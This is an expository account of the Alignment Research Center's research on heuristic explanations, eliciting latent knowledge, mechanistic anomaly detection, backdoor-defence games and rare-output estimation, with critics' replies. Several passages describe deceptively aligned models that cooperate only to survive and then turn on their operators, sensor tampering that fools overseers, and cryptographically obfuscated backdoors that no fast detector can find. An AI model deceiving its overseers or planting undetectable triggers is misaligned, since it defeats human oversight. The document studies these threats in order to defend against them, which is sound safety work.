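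They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed, which matters if an AI might one day supply the arguments.

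Christiano and colleagues also wanted an estimator to accept arguments that mathematicians find convincing, such as the one for twin primes, and to keep the resulting estimate even when it also receives misleading arguments. They planned to publish more examples and keep a private set for testing proposed estimators. They thought any existing estimator precise enough to test would also accept bad arguments for false conclusions.

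Their own best attempt was *cumulant propagation*, which works through a computation one step at a time, tracking averages, covariances and similar quantities for larger groups of variables. For example, suppose a computation multiplies (*z*₁ + *z*₂) by (1 + *z*₂), where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent random inputs with average 0 and variance 1. Multiplying the averages of the two factors gives 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain *z*₂, so their covariance is 1, and adding it to the estimate gives the true average, 1.

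Tracking the covariance of every pair of values in a computation with *n* steps takes about *n*² operations. To save time, the estimator can track only the covariances that a supplied argument lists as important. But then it can return a negative estimate for the average of a squared real number, which can't be negative. For logic circuits, it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. Fixing this was ARC's research priority for formalising the presumption of independence.

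### What sampling leaves out

One alternative to a heuristic argument is sampling, which means running the computation on many random inputs and counting the results. Christiano and colleagues agreed that if a circuit outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, that is better evidence than a heuristic argument would be that it nearly always outputs 1, because with sampling there is no hidden connection to overlook. Sampling does badly on very rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup> from 2<sup>−512</sup> takes about 2<sup>256</sup> samples. But their main complaint was that sampling doesn't explain *why* the circuit outputs 1, as it works equally well on a circuit that someone has scrambled beyond recognition.

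This is crucial for ELK, because counting pictures won't distinguish a fake diamond from a real one. ARC therefore wanted *deductive* estimators, which work forwards from a computation's structure to its output, rather than ones that observe outputs and infer that some structure must be responsible. Christiano and colleagues could not define this distinction formally. Banning randomness isn't enough, because an estimator could test a fixed list of random-looking inputs and explain as little as random sampling would.

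They also thought explanations come in degrees. Checking every possible input proves what a circuit does, but replaces one surprising fact with a long list of equally surprising ones. They suggested scoring an explanation by the log of the probability it gives the behaviour, minus the explanation's length. They considered this exact formula unreasonable, because not every step of an argument is equally surprising, but hoped for a better one along the same lines.

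The approach assumes that there is an explanation to find. In 1853, Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4, and a heuristic reason emerged only decades later. Christiano and colleagues thought most well-studied regularities of this kind now have an explanation. They conjectured that some deductive estimator would rate every true statement as at least plausible once given the right arguments, so that "everything happens for a reason". This conjecture is an early form of what ARC later called the no-coincidence principle. They doubted that anyone could prove the conjecture for an interesting estimator, and named the consistency of strong axiom systems as the best candidate for an exception.

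### From an explanation to a flagged theft

ARC called this approach to ELK *mechanistic anomaly detection* (MAD), which means flagging an output that looks good for a different reason than outputs did in training. In his July 2023 interview with Xu, Filan introduced the paper on independence as a step towards defining such anomalies mathematically.

In Christiano's example, the designers collect cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In these cases, the predictor's output has a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. The explanation may be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change.

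In a new case, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predictor again forecasts an unchanged picture, but the atoms have changed, so the explanation from training doesn't account for this forecast. The system flags the plan that led to it. It would also flag tampering with the cameras, because they would no longer pick up light from the diamond. Christiano argued that it would even flag a replica perfect down to the last atom. The original stays put because its atoms are stable under small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

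ARC had not proved any link in this chain for trained networks:

| Link | Status in 2022–2023 |
|---|---|
| The designers can collect training cases with almost no tampering | Assumed |
| There is a formal definition of "explanation" | Only described, through wanted properties that no known estimator met |
| An algorithm can find the explanation at an affordable cost | Conjectured |
| An algorithm can check whether the explanation covers a new case | Only described |
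| Tampering always works by a distinct mechanism, and distinct mechanisms can be told apart | Conjectured |
| A flag can separate tampering from a clever new defence | Only described |

Checking a new case is hard because the diamond can appear safe for many reasons, and training may include a little undetected tampering. Suppose that among the training cases where the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90%, a guard stopped a thief in 9.99%, and tampering fooled the cameras in 0.01%. The designers don't know which causes are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1% of these cases.

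The proposed algorithm considers every partial explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the training cases. In this example, such an explanation can leave out tampering but not the guard. The algorithm then finds the one that accounts for the least of the new picture. If a thief has tampered with the cameras, the explanation without tampering accounts for none of the picture, so the algorithm flags it. If a guard has stopped a thief, every allowed explanation includes the guard, so the picture is not flagged.

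The algorithm must select whole mechanisms, like terms in a sum. If it could sort individual cases into good and bad, as a trained classifier can, the test would be meaningless. Even an algorithm that works as intended can raise false alarms. Christiano imagined a billion equally common causes of a safe-looking diamond and a limit of one in a billion for the bad ones. The algorithm could leave out any single harmless cause and flag the cases it produced. He considered this manageable because the designers could lower the limit or have the AI choose plans with a more normal mix of causes.

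He was more worried about new but legitimate causes. If nobody attempts a robbery in training, an AI that later stops a robber with a clever defence has kept the diamond safe for an unfamiliar reason, and the system may flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, wrote that the typical important case looks more like this one. This is a serious objection for ELK because the designers want an AI that finds plans people would not have thought of.

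Christiano suggested using several sensors as a remedy. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond also reports that nothing has moved. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or a clever defence stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. They also agree if a robber tampers with both, even though the diamond is not safe. The algorithm would look for the earliest point where the normal causes of the two readings meet, and accept new events that pass through it. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple explanations, such as those from cumulant propagation, but had mostly put it aside until he knew more about how explanations would work.

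He also hoped that MAD would help with deceptive alignment. If a model behaved well only to survive, and then turned against its operators, its outputs would have a new cause. MAD could flag this, and the operators could shut the model down and retrain it. He acknowledged that a flag might not be enough in a high-stakes situation, where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic or nobody might be able to judge the flagged case. Critics later questioned other parts of the argument for anomaly detection.

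For experiments, he recommended models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours trained into a model and triggered by particular inputs. The task is to recognise when an output is due to the backdoor. It is easy to set up and score, and involves two clearly different mechanisms. ARC itself was working on a theoretical version of this task, limited to models for which covariance propagation accurately predicts behaviour in training.

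### Can anyone find the explanations?

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divided the plan into three problems: defining explanations, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour is due to a given explanation. He expected significant progress on the definition and the check over the next six months. He had no simple argument that finding explanations should be feasible, and called this problem the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

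His first thought was that an explanation might be no larger than the model it explains. An explanation of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (weights), could then have up to 175 billion parameters itself. That would be far too long for a person to read, but training could perhaps search for it alongside the model.

He found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. Patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid and can create a correlation between two distant sensors. The rules take only about 200 bits to state, but a correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. Yet such a pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find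 it.

Christiano generalised this into a conjecture that finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model. He had no clear counterexample, but claimed only that the conjecture looked plausible so far. He also offered a partial defence of ARC's work in case the conjecture failed. A formal definition would turn finding explanations into a precise search problem, which is an improvement on the philosophical vagueness that alignment usually involves. It could also give a clear target and a way to measure success to researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out what the parts of a network do. ARC's plan needed some of the same advances as theirs, though its explanations would not have to be short enough for people to understand.

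This defence works only if ARC solves the other two problems. Christiano himself worried that the plan might just move the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". Even then, a formal definition would be some progress, but ARC did not have one in 2022.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

A more basic question is whether an efficient test for tampering must exist. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano studied this using a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, we pick a smaller number *a* at random and check whether *a<sup>n</sup>* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Almost all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

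The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes through a different, simpler mechanism, since its only prime factor is itself.

If we knew only this test and asked an AI for a large "prime" with some other rare property, we might get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for actions that look good on camera could lead to tampering. If nothing can efficiently tell the two mechanisms apart, then in some sense the AI doesn't know which of them it has chosen, and asking it to be honest won't help.

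Primes are not a true counterexample, because mathematicians now have efficient tests that work on Carmichael numbers. But they knew the simpler test long before they found a better one in the 1970s, and Christiano knew of no automatic way to get from the simpler test to a better one. He had not found an example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test could tell apart. He didn't think this lack of counterexamples was strong evidence, because a claim about all possible circuits is very bold and "distinct mechanism" was too vague for others to look for counterexamples.

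He put the odds at "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and enough to rule out tampering. This is consistent with his 50% odds in 2021 that ELK is solvable in the worst case, because the new figure covers only what he called "plan A". But if no efficient method could recognise tampering, training a reporter with a cleverer penalty would also fail, since gradient descent can't find a reporter that doesn't exist. Interpretability would fail for the same reason.

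The fallbacks were less developed. Designers could make sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task honestly is easier, but Christiano found it frightening to rely on powerful AIs being unable to tamper when they wanted to. Designers could also try to ensure that tampering never happens by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in whatever system proposes the actions. Or they could define "knowing", which the 2021 report had put off, well enough to check that an AI understands its own tampering.

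### What ARC told applicants in 2023

In mid-2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which sought people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. ARC's theory team then had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton. The notice described research that had reached "concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science". It presented heuristic explanations both as a formal basis for mechanistic interpretability and as a way to notice when a network handles a new input abnormally.

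The notice's list of open work is more informative about progress. In November 2022, Christiano had hoped to publish an improved algorithm for heuristic arguments "soon", but the notice still listed the problems with cumulant propagation among those that new staff might help to fix. ARC offered outsiders some self-contained mathematical problems that were precise enough to share, but it called these unusually well posed, and much of the remaining work lay between formal mathematics and informal questions. ARC had made parts of the agenda more concrete but did not yet have the definition on which the plan depended.

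In the notice, ARC gave no odds of success and no date for a solution. It promised an update on progress within weeks and invited applications until at least the end of August. In January 2024, ARC paused hiring and said it expected to resume in the second half of the year.

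## 2024 to early 2025: the papers that tested parts of the plan

In late 2024, ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, in which Jacob Hilton laid out the agenda as a diagram of problems joined by arrows. Each arrow means that solving one problem should help solve another. For some problems, every problem that leads into them must be solved first, while for others solving any one would be enough.

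ARC planned to use heuristic explanations for two tasks. The first is *mechanism distinction*, which means telling apart outputs that look alike but arise in different ways. ARC found mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) the most promising approach to this. The second is *low probability estimation* (LPE), which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. Both should help with *alignment robustness*, which means ensuring that a model that behaves well in training still does so in unfamiliar situations. Mechanism distinction should also help with ELK.

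Commenters soon questioned whether so much should depend on heuristic explanations. ARC's 2024 papers allow a partial check, because each bears on one or two of the arrows.

### Rare outputs in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the part of the plan that uses heuristic explanations for low probability estimation (LPE). Behaviour too rare to show up in random tests can still matter, because people may run a model on far more inputs than it saw in training, and an attacker may search for inputs that trigger the behaviour.

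To catch deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggested defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model might meet at least a tiny probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution. "Catastrophe" would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not trigger it by accident.

Wu and Hilton's experiment was much simpler. It used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Each model reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and outputs the one with the highest score. Wu and Hilton wrote eight recipes for random inputs, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled Spanish words. For each recipe and model, they chose up to 256 target tokens and asked how often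 the model would output each one.

The true probabilities lay between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on 2<sup>32</sup> inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 2<sup>16</sup> runs, or 65,536, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more likely and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the altered distribution, each hit on it is weighted by 1/1,000. The first method favours individual tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

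The other two methods model the network's internal values, or *activations*. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more ambitious one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, applies the presumption of independence:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record its activations just before it computes the final scores.
2. Split each record into two parts, *a* and *b*, chosen so that they are uncorrelated across the *n* runs.
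3. Presume that *a* and *b* are independent, and combine every *a* with every *b*. This gives *n*² artificial records.
4. Count the share of these for which the model would output the target.

Recombining the two parts of 65,536 runs in this way yields about 4.3 billion artificial records. This helps only if both parts influence the output. If the target appears whenever *a* alone is extreme, recombining adds nothing, and detecting a target of probability *p* still takes about 1/*p* runs. If the two parts contribute equally, detection takes about 1/√*p* runs, so a target with *p* = 10<sup>−8</sup> takes about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

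Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with this loss:

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so false reassurance raises the loss more than a false alarm does. Because the loss is undefined when *q* is 0, the researchers first fitted a simple curve to each method's outputs. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

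| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Neither method built on activations beat importance sampling on average. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than a constant guess, but it had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input type (Spanish tokens in the one-layer model). The gap between it and the better importance sampling method also grew as the models got deeper, from 0.33 to 0.44 to 0.68. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but a growing gap is a bad sign for a method meant to work on large networks.

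With many more runs, Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. Wu and Hilton took this as evidence that the independence assumption was poor. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, for instance if both are unusually large on the same few inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same objection. It adds that language models have extreme activations that remain after the step meant to remove correlations, and that this mainly causes the method to overestimate rare events. It also criticises importance sampling because it often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero.

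ARC stayed interested in activations because of that second weakness. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, as does *red-teaming*, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Wu and Hilton imagined a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles the input into 256 bits. It isn't feasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash can be estimated as 2<sup>−256</sup> by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. Training it to lower an estimate based on activations would be a new technique, which Wu and Hilton didn't try.

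The experiment was a limited test of heuristic explanations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition starts from thousands of real runs and assumes independence only at the last step, so it derives nothing directly from the weights of the earlier layers. Its weak results are therefore little evidence against an explanation that follows the whole computation, but they don't support one. The behaviour was also artificial. Each input token was random and independent of the others, and a developer worried about a single output token could filter it out, whereas the dangerous cases involve long outputs or a series of actions. ARC later adopted a narrower standard for such estimates, the matching sampling principle.

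### A game about hidden triggers

In 2022, ARC recommended models with backdoors as a test case for MAD. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turned this test case into a mathematical game. Christiano had left ARC by then, and did his part of the work before April 2024.

The game uses a class of functions F, each of which takes a string of *n* bits and returns 0 or 1.

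1. An attacker chooses a function *f* from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input *x*\* drawn from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from F, which must answer differently from *f* on the trigger but may differ from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

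In symbols, the attacker's choice has to satisfy:

Pr<sub>*x*∼D</sub>[*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε and *f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*)

The attacker knows the defender's strategy. The defender can read the full description of the function and see its answers on random inputs. The defender can win half the time by guessing. Cryptographers had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by inspecting the model alone, so the defender judges one input at a time.

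Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has chosen *f*. Suppose the attacker could see the trigger first, and F contained the functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could choose an *f* that returns 1 on the trigger and an *f*\* that returns 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. Either way, the defender would see a function and an input unrelated to the one where it returns 1, and could do no better than guess.

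For a defender with unlimited computation, Christiano and colleagues proved almost exactly when defence works. The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number *d* of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

Here Θ(*d*ε) means *d*ε up to a constant factor. If *d* is 1,000, the defender can win reliably only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one input in 1,000. To win, the defender takes many small samples of the function's outputs, uses each sample to predict the output on the suspicious input, and takes the majority prediction. Because the samples are small, most contain no altered inputs, so the majority prediction matches the output of *f*. If the given function's output differs from that prediction,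 the defender flags the input.

This strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders that must run quickly. They proved that if an algorithm can quickly learn the functions in F from examples, a fast defence exists. A fast defence can also exist when no algorithm can learn F quickly, at least in an idealised setting where every program has access to the same random function.

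They then proved that circuits in general have no fast defence, under two widely used cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that there is an efficient *obfuscator*, a program that rewrites circuits so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. The attacker uses a secret key to build a function whose answers look random. To insert the backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer on the trigger, writes the opposite answer into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. The defender knows the trigger but can't check the answer without the missing part of the key. No fast defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though the attacker changes the answer on only one of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs.

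This limits worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks can imitate circuits, so a fast detector that sees only a finished network can't be reliable on every network. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation. They found it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, as the difficulty of reverse-engineering networks already suggests.

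Christiano and colleagues also suggested that knowing how a model was trained might make detection possible. Developers have access to the whole training process, and in the game, a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. They called for versions of the game that tell the defender more about how the function was produced. They did not show that a record of training would be enough to detect a trigger in a real network.

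### Looking at how the answer came about

The same paper contains one success for the kind of defence that ARC wanted. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an answer when it reaches the end of a branch. For trees of limited size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the tests applied before the answer and raise the alarm if there were too many.

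This is because very few inputs reach a deep branch. In a tree with 1,000 branch ends, the chance that a random input passes through 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a million. If *f* and *f*\* both answered the trigger after only a few questions, they would also disagree on every other input that follows the same paths, and the attacker would have changed too many answers. So at least one of the two paths is long, and it is probably the one in *f*\*, because the attacker chose *f* before the trigger was picked at random.

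Christiano and colleagues called such a defence *mechanistic*, because it looks at how the function computed its answer instead of learning a substitute from examples. The defence takes no longer than running the decision tree once. But a decision tree's route to its answer is easy to see, while the route in even slightly more complex functions can be hard to see. Thomas Read found a formula made of AND and OR gates that differs from a simpler formula on a single input. Every gate in Read's formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight on random inputs, so a defender can't detect that input by looking for a gate that receives a rare combination. Rewriting the formula exposes the rare event, but the defender would first have to know how to rewrite it. Christiano and colleagues left open whether all formulas of moderate size have a fast defence.

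In the analogy to alignment, *f* stands for a cooperative model, *f*\* for a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger for an input on which the second model stops cooperating. The analogy fails for random triggers, because a deceptive model's behaviour comes from its architecture and training data, and it need not have a backdoor that would work for a trigger chosen by chance. Defences that rely on learning are especially doubtful against deceptive models, because a similar learning process produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues expected mechanistic defences to carry over better, but had few examples of them.

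### An estimator that cannot predict its own mistakes

Both applications need a definition of a good heuristic estimator, which ARC had lacked since 2022. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the 20 digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate should be 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating all 20 digits gives the true value, 78.

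Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π. The first property, *iterated estimation*, says that whenever Π′ is part of Π:

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′)

When an estimator has been given only some of the arguments, its prediction of its later estimate should equal its current estimate. Before the first calculation, it should predict a next estimate of 90. If it predicted 91, its current estimate should already be 91. A second property extends this to other quantities, so that the estimate of one quantity does not help predict the error in the estimate of another.

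Neither property helps much in finding an estimator. An estimator that recognised questions about its own output could satisfy the first property by outputting the required answer. Even the simplest case of either property involves the estimator's own code, so the properties don't determine what it should estimate for simple expressions.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore tried a more concrete version, called *accuracy*. Suppose *f*(*Y*) is an estimate of *Y*, and *X* is some other quantity that is easy to compute. Over a known distribution D of problems, the error should be unrelated to *X*:

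𝔼<sub>*Y*∼D</sub>[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*))*X*] = 0

If this fails, adding some multiple of *X* to the estimate would improve it. The hope was that an estimator could take in several arguments and be accurate with respect to all of them.

The first trial problem was to find the average product of *n* normally distributed variables. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. Four variables have three such pairings, but 20 variables have more than 650 million. An argument that covers only some of the pairings gives a partial sum. Combining two partial sums accurately by weighting them requires counting the pairings they share, which the researchers proved is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem. They conjectured that no fast method of any kind gives an exactly accurate combination. They found an approximate method, but it becomes much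 slower when the partial sums are nearly the same.

The second trial problem was the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. In a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Presuming independence in one way gives an estimate based on the row totals, ½ × 3 × 7 = 10.5, and presuming it in another gives one based on the column totals, ½ × 4 × 6 = 12. The accurate way of combining these with a third estimate, based on the total of the whole table, sometimes gives a negative result for a table of positive numbers, even though the permanent of such a table must be positive. A more natural combination avoids this, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

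The researchers concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to formalize their principle. This negative result is useful because it rules out a natural candidate for clear reasons. But ARC still lacked the definition it had called central two years earlier.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also needed a better way to score explanations than the formula that Christiano and colleagues had put forward in 2022. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* offers one that counts everything in bits:

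Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible input combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each output now carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, so the total is:

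1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107 bits

The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Describing this pattern takes 22 more bits, 15 for the positions of the NOT gates and 7 for the matching of AND with OR. The circuit therefore has the form "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

ARC proposed to set up a general explanation with adjustable parts and use gradient descent to lower its total surprise. This would probably have to happen while the model was training, to account for how the model came to be as it is, including any backdoors. That is consistent with what the obfuscated circuits showed. In the worked example, noticing only the pattern of NOT gates lowers total surprise from 107.25 to 107.17 bits, and nearly all the reduction comes with the last step. A search that follows small improvements could easily stop before then.

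ARC said in its overview that surprise accounting was still informal and that many details were missing. Hilton added that explaining everything a model does would probably be too hard, so the search for explanations has to concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic. Hilton also warned against cherry-picking, since a biased choice of explanation would bias the estimate.

ARC had one heuristic explanation of a trained network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network. ARC's Gabriel Wu produced a heuristic explanation of the same model that estimated these interactions instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer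 to the true accuracy. This is good evidence that not requiring proof can help. But the explanation was based on an analysis that people had already worked out for a very simple task, so it doesn't show that an algorithm could find such an explanation.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers stated the *no-coincidence principle*: if something that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* cites the principle as an important motivation, and it matches a conjecture ARC made in 2022. ARC's methods can work in the worst case only if the principle holds for any behaviour a model might have, and Hilton acknowledged that counterexamples could be an obstacle. He listed empirical regularities as a separate difficulty. For example, the value of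 a queen relative to a pawn follows from the rules of chess, but perhaps for no simpler reason than how games tend to turn out.

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. In early 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which replaces it with a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*. These are circuits in which the output always determines the input. Let *C* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and let P(*C*) be this property:

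There is no input *x* ending in *n* zeros for which *C*(*x*) also ends in *n* zeros.

For a random circuit, P(*C*) would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so we would expect about 2<sup>*n*</sup> such inputs. With *n* = 10, that is about 1,000, but P(*C*) is true only if there are none.

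The conjecture is that there is a fast (polynomial-time) checking algorithm V, which takes a circuit *C* and a piece of advice π and returns 1 or 0, such that:

- for every *C* with P(*C*), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, with V(*C*, π) = 1
- for at least 99% of random circuits *C*, V(*C*, π) = 0 for every π.

The advice serves as the explanation. Whenever the coincidence happens, there must be a reasonably short explanation that the checker accepts, and for 99% of random circuits the checker must accept no explanation. The checker can make mistakes on the other 1%, so the explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If the conjecture allowed no mistakes, it would require short proofs that most computer scientists believe do not always exist.

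Refuting this conjecture outright would be very hard. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, which V could check, so the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, a famous open problem in complexity theory. Researchers could still find evidence against the conjecture, such as a family of circuits that have the property for no apparent reason. Even a proof of the conjecture would show only that the explanations exist, not that anyone could find them in a reasonable time.

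John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson brought the conjecture closer to machine learning later in 2025, in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. A version for neural networks needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, or a striking pattern in the outputs might not be a coincidence at all. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that very wide networks with random weights behave this way exactly when their *activation function* σ, the fixed nonlinear function applied at each neuron, has an average of zero:

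𝔼<sub>*z*∼N(0,1)</sub>[σ(*z*)] = 0

The input *z* follows a standard bell curve. The function tanh meets the condition. The widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not, because its average output is about 0.4. Subtracting that average fixes this. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed such networks as a good setting for the conjecture but did not prove it. Their result covers untrained networks, whereas ARC's plan needs explanations for trained ones.

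### Which arrows had evidence

The table sets the arrows in Hilton's overview, and the assumptions behind them, against what ARC had by early 2025.

| Part of the plan | Evidence by early 2025 |
|---|---|
| A formal definition of a heuristic explanation | No accepted definition, and one candidate property rejected after two trial problems |
| An algorithm that finds explanations | None for a trained network, only an explanation that followed people's analysis of one small transformer |
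| Every behaviour has an explanation | A precise conjecture about circuits, unproved |
| From heuristic explanations to LPE | One experiment, in which a loosely related method beat ordinary sampling and lost to importance sampling |
| From heuristic explanations to mechanism distinction | A fast defence for small decision trees, and a proof that no fast defence covers all circuits |
| From LPE to alignment robustness | Argument only |
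| From mechanism distinction to alignment robustness | An analogy with backdoors, with a flaw that its inventors pointed out |
| From mechanism distinction to ELK | None |

The last row matters most for ELK. None of these papers trained a reporter or showed a trained predictor producing a reassuring picture for the wrong reason. The case for that arrow was still Christiano's 2022 argument about diamonds and cameras.

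## 2025: a former researcher's critique, other critics and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had become very sceptical of its plan, and in 2025 he published three posts explaining why. ARC supported him in writing them and announced them on its blog.

Matolcsi compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. At the Liverpool end, mathematicians and experimenters were laying bricks by studying tiny networks. At the New York end, other researchers were already laying the road by working out how to use heuristic explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, and said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. But he thought the research might well produce some useful technique anyway. He also warned that he had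 probably misrepresented ARC's views in places.

Jacob Hilton, speaking for himself, replied in the comments in 2025. Christiano added replies in 2026, the year he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he had come back as executive director. By then, he thought ARC had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions.

### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi's biggest fear was that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of the 2008 election and everything that led up to it, but its weights don't contain that history. The pairing is an *empirical regularity*, a fact learned from data, with no further explanation inside the network.

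Once ARC accepts such facts, it has to say which ones qualify. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where someone asks it to. If this also counts as an empirical regularity, nobody has to explain it, and a deceptively aligned model passes. Matolcsi didn't know where to draw the line. He noticed that the team often shelved its hardest questions until it could solve this problem, and he came to think the project was most likely to fail there.

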